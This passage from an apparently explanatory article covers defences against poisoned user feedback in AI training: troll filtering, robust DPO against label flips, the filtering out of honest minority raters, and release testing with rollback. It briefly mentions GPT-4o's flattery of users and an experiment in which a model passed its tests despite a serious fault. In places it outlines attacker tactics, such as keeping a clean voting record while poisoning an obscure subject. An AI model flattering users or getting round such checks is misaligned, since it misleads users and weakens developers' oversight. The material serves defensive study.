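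The researchers divided the examples into several parts. For each part, they trained a classifier on the other parts and compared its predictions with the users' labels. A disagreement was a sign of a possible false label. They then tried several ways of using these signs:

- Per-example removal discards every example on which the classifier and the user disagree.
- Per-user removal discards everything from users who disagree too often.
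- Combined removal discards the worst users entirely and the suspicious examples of everyone else.
- Soft per-user removal gives each example a score that depends partly on the user's other labels.

The formula for that score is:

score(x) = α f(x) + (1 − α) g(x)

Here f(x) is the probability that the classifier gives to the user's label, and g(x) is the average of that probability over the same user's other examples. The number α, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight f(x) gets. Suppose α is 0.5 and two users submit the same label, for which f(x) is 0.5. If the first user's other labels average 0.9 and the second user's average 0.2, their scores are 0.7 and 0.35. With a cut-off of 0.5, the system keeps the label from the first, more trustworthy user and drops the identical label from the second.

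The table shows the final classifier's error rate on clean data, with safe and unsafe text counting equally, so that guessing would give 50%.

| Method | Helpers only | Half the users reverse most labels | Half the users mark subtly unsafe text as safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 4% | 31% | 21% |
| Per-example removal | 5% | 19% | 31% |
| Per-user removal | 6% | 23% | 38% |
| Combined removal | 5% | 12% | 28% |
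| Soft per-user removal | 4% | 15% | 30% |
| Perfect removal of troll data | 4% | 8% | 5% |

Combined removal cut the error rate from 31% to 12% when users reversed labels. Removing all of a user's examples did worse than removing individual examples, because even a troll who lies 80% of the time supplies some correct labels. The best approach considered each user's record but did not rely on it completely.

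The last kind of troll supplied only unsafe text with no obvious warning signs, such as swear words, and always labelled it safe. Against these trolls, all four defences in the table made the classifier worse than having no defence. Ju and colleagues suggest this was partly because the classifier had no correctly labelled examples of the same kind from which to learn that the trolls' labels were false.

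That failure matters for feedback poisoning, because there is likewise little honest feedback to counter false votes on an obscure subject. The attacker could also keep an excellent record by voting honestly on everything else.

The researchers also tested the approach on real conversations with BlenderBot 3. Paid raters judged 527 user messages, and scoring each message together with the same person's other messages identified the poor ones better than scoring it alone. This is good evidence that troublemakers tend to misbehave repeatedly, but the test covered only messages and included no votes.

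### Removing the most influential comparisons

Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) propose a newer defence that doesn't try to find the culprits. In *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, they consider an attacker who reverses up to K of the comparisons used in DPO. Before training, they calculate how far each comparison would push the model in the wrong direction if someone reversed it, then remove the K comparisons with the highest scores, even if nothing about them looks suspicious. A gentler version keeps these comparisons but gives them less weight.

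The method needs no clean data and no guess about the attacker's goal, though the company has to guess K. Yang and colleagues prove a limit on how far an average training step can differ from an honest one. If N is the number of comparisons, S the sum of the K highest scores, and δ the highest score left after removal, the limit is:

(S + Kδ) / N + Kδ / (N − K)

The first part is the most harm that discarding comparisons can do, and the second is the most that surviving false labels can do. If the company removed nothing, the worst attack could distort the step by S/N. With invented figures of N = 10,000, K = 100, S = 18 and δ = 0.05, that is 0.0018, while the limit with the defence is 0.0028. The proven limit is always higher than the worst case without any defence, because it is S/N plus another term.

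The defence can still help. Discarding comparisons does much less harm if the remaining ones contain the same information, and in experiments on three public datasets, removal helped most when the attacker had reversed the most influential comparisons. But the mathematics applies to a much simpler kind of model than a chatbot, and the tests outside that setting used only small models. The attack also reversed existing comparisons, whereas an ordinary user's prompts and votes would add new examples.

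### How honest minorities get filtered out

Most of these defences treat disagreement as a warning sign, but honest people disagree too. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* lists systematic differences between raters as an ordinary source of noise in preference data.

Suppose 50 of 1,000 raters speak a dialect in which a certain word is friendly, while the other 950 consider it an insult. The 50 will repeatedly reject answers that "correct" the word. They disagree with the majority, agree with one another and concentrate on one subject, as 50 attackers might. A rule that removes users who often disagree with the majority will remove them, and the next model will correct their speech more confidently.

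Ju and colleagues' results show that filters discard good data even when nobody is attacking. With helpers only, per-user removal raised the error rate from 4% to 6%. When trolls were present, only 54% of the data discarded by combined removal came from trolls. The average error rates don't show how the harm was distributed among users. With an increase of two percentage points, everyone may have had slightly worse results, or the error rate for one user in 20 may have risen from 4% to 44% while everyone else's stayed the same (0.05 × 40 = 2).

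Companies can reduce this risk by looking at how accounts behave as well as what they prefer. Fifty dialect speakers probably joined at different times, pay with different cards and use the product for many purposes, while fifty fake accounts may have appeared in the same week and voted on only one issue. A person should also read a sample of the discarded feedback, especially any cluster, since it may be an attack or the first report of a real fault.

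### Testing the new model and keeping the old one

A company can hold new feedback for a few weeks before training on it, which gives it time to find fake accounts and delete them along with their votes. This delay suits a chatbot that the company updates every few months, but it would remove the main advantage of a system like Cursor's, which learns from users within hours.

Before each release, the company can also ask the old and new models the same fixed questions and compare the answers. The experiment by Hillel and colleagues and GPT-4o's flattery both showed that a model can pass its tests despite a serious fault. Adding more general questions doesn't help if none of them cover the attacker's subject.

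The company can use the votes to choose better questions. An attacker has to vote on the subject of the attack, so the company can search the records for subjects that have suddenly attracted unusual numbers of votes. It can then ask both models open questions about those subjects and have a person read any answers that changed. This would catch ordinary improvements as often as attacks, but the reading is manageable if the list of subjects is short.

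Finally, the company can keep the previous model ready to restore, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. The company also needs a record of which feedback went into each version. Without one, it can undo the latest update but can't tell which votes to leave out of the next one.
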